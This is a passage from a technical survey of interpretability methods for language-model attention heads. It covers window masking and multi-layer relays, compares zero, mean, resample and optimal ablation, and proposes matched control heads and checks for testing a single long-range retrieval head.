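A window mask also does not block the relays between layers described earlier. The table shows two routes a fact could take through three layers, with one head moving it in each layer.

| Layer | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token 1,000 to 9,700 (8,700 tokens) | Token 1,000 to 1,200 (200 tokens) |
| 2 | Token 9,700 to 9,850 (150 tokens) | Token 1,200 to 1,400 (200 tokens) |
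| 3 | Token 9,850 to 10,000 (150 tokens) | Token 1,400 to 1,600 (200 tokens) |

On the long route, removing any of the three heads breaks the chain, but a 256-token window breaks it only in layer 1. The last head, which delivers the fact, reads it from 150 tokens back. A detector that uses only attention from the answer position, like Bayram's main one, would miss the long-range head. LOCOS would miss it too, because it counts only a head's direct effect on the answer.

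As in the DuoAttention tests, a mask that starts late can miss the crucial step. The layer 1 head has already moved the fact to token 9,700 by the time the model begins to answer, so the mask should be in place from the start of the prompt. Applying the mask separately to the document, the question and the answer would also show when the head reads the fact.

On the short route, the model uses a fact from 600 tokens back, although no head reads further than 200. Even restricting every head to 256 tokens changes nothing. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gives the maximum reach of $L$ layers with a window of $W$ tokens, counting the current one, as

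$$L(W-1)$$

When every head is restricted to 256 tokens, information can travel at most 765 tokens through three layers and 8,160 through 32. Both models can therefore reach a fact 600 tokens back, so if one fails to use it, distance beyond the model's reach can't be the reason. In the 32-layer model, a fact more than 8,160 tokens back can't reach the answer through local windows alone, unless it is among the sink tokens. Real models probably can't use the full reach because, as *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) points out, a route with several steps is harder to learn.

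When only one head is masked, relays remain possible even if the needle is beyond this limit, because the other heads can still read the whole context. To test whether one head can retrieve the fact by itself, researchers would have to restrict all the others and leave that head unrestricted.

### What takes the place of the head's output

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation partly because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to see how far apart the usual replacements are. Let $a$ be one component's value on the original prompt, $m$ the midpoint between that and its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and $v$ the replacement. Their dose is then

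$$\lambda = \frac{v-m}{a-m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and -1 reverses it. If the component has a value of 10 on one prompt and 6 on the other, the midpoint is 8. Replacing 10 with 8 gives a dose of 0, but replacing it with 0 gives a dose of -4, which is four times as far below the midpoint as the other prompt's value. Ahmad and colleagues found linear responses only for doses between -1 and 1, so the effect of a dose of -4 is hard to predict.

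Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing happens when the replacement misleads later layers, for example by suggesting a different input or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

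$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction for input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its prediction when the component's output is $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The constant doesn't depend on the input, so using it removes all the information the component's output carried about that input. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement, as in resample ablation, only chooses among constants that do at least as much harm as the best one. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

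They compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 Small. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components matches the ranking produced by swapping in outputs from a prompt with different names, which is much like the patched knockout described earlier.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with swapped names |
|---|---|---|
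| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was not needed to delete its information. The ablation method also affects how many heads seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced them with their mean values.

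Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of backup heads, because other heads can still compensate while the constant is optimized. A head with a perfect backup would still score close to zero. Like other knockouts, optimal ablation also doesn't test whether a head relies on distant context.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses another replacement, which gives equal weight to every token the head may read, as zeroing the head's query would. Window masking instead still lets the head select, but from fewer tokens. If the sinks remain visible, a head that finds no match can put its weight on them, as it normally does, so spoofing should be limited.

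No replacement is best for every purpose, so it makes sense to check whether a finding depends on which one is used. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

### Better control heads

Random heads from the same layers may have much smaller effects than the heads under test. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal shifted the model's output. When they removed one of these sets instead of the name movers, a known backup outranked another head only 40% of the time, which is no better than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

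A matched control for a long-range head could be a head in the same layer whose removal shifts predictions on ordinary text by the same amount. The control should also attend little to the needle. Otherwise, the control group may contain retrieval heads that the detector missed, as apparently happened in Bayram's test of Mistral.

### Checks for a single head

Head 19 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B-80K had the highest retrieval score in Wu and colleagues' list. To show that this head brings in a code from 20,000 tokens back, researchers would need several results together:

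1. **The loss depends on the window.** With the sinks visible and the mask in place from the start of the prompt, the loss on the code's first token rises. As the window grows, the damage disappears only when the window reaches the code. If it disappears earlier, the head may be reading a copy that another head moved closer.
2. **The mask is harmless when the code is nearby.** The same mask causes little loss when the code is inside the window and there are no rival codes.
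3. **The content matters.** With no mask, the head reads the distant keys and values from a copy of the prompt that contains a different code of the same length. The model's prediction moves towards that code.
4. **Backups don't change the conclusion.** The researchers repeat the mask with the other leading retrieval heads masked as well, and report the change in loss both ways.
5. **Matched heads do less.** Masking control heads of similar depth and overall effect causes much less damage, on prompts that the researchers didn't use to choose any of the heads.

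The third result is the most informative because it comes from changing the distant fact without leaving a gap in the text. If the mask raises the loss but swapping the code has no effect, the head probably depends on something else in the distant text. If the mask and the swap have an effect only when other heads are masked, the head can retrieve the code, but the intact model doesn't rely on that head alone.
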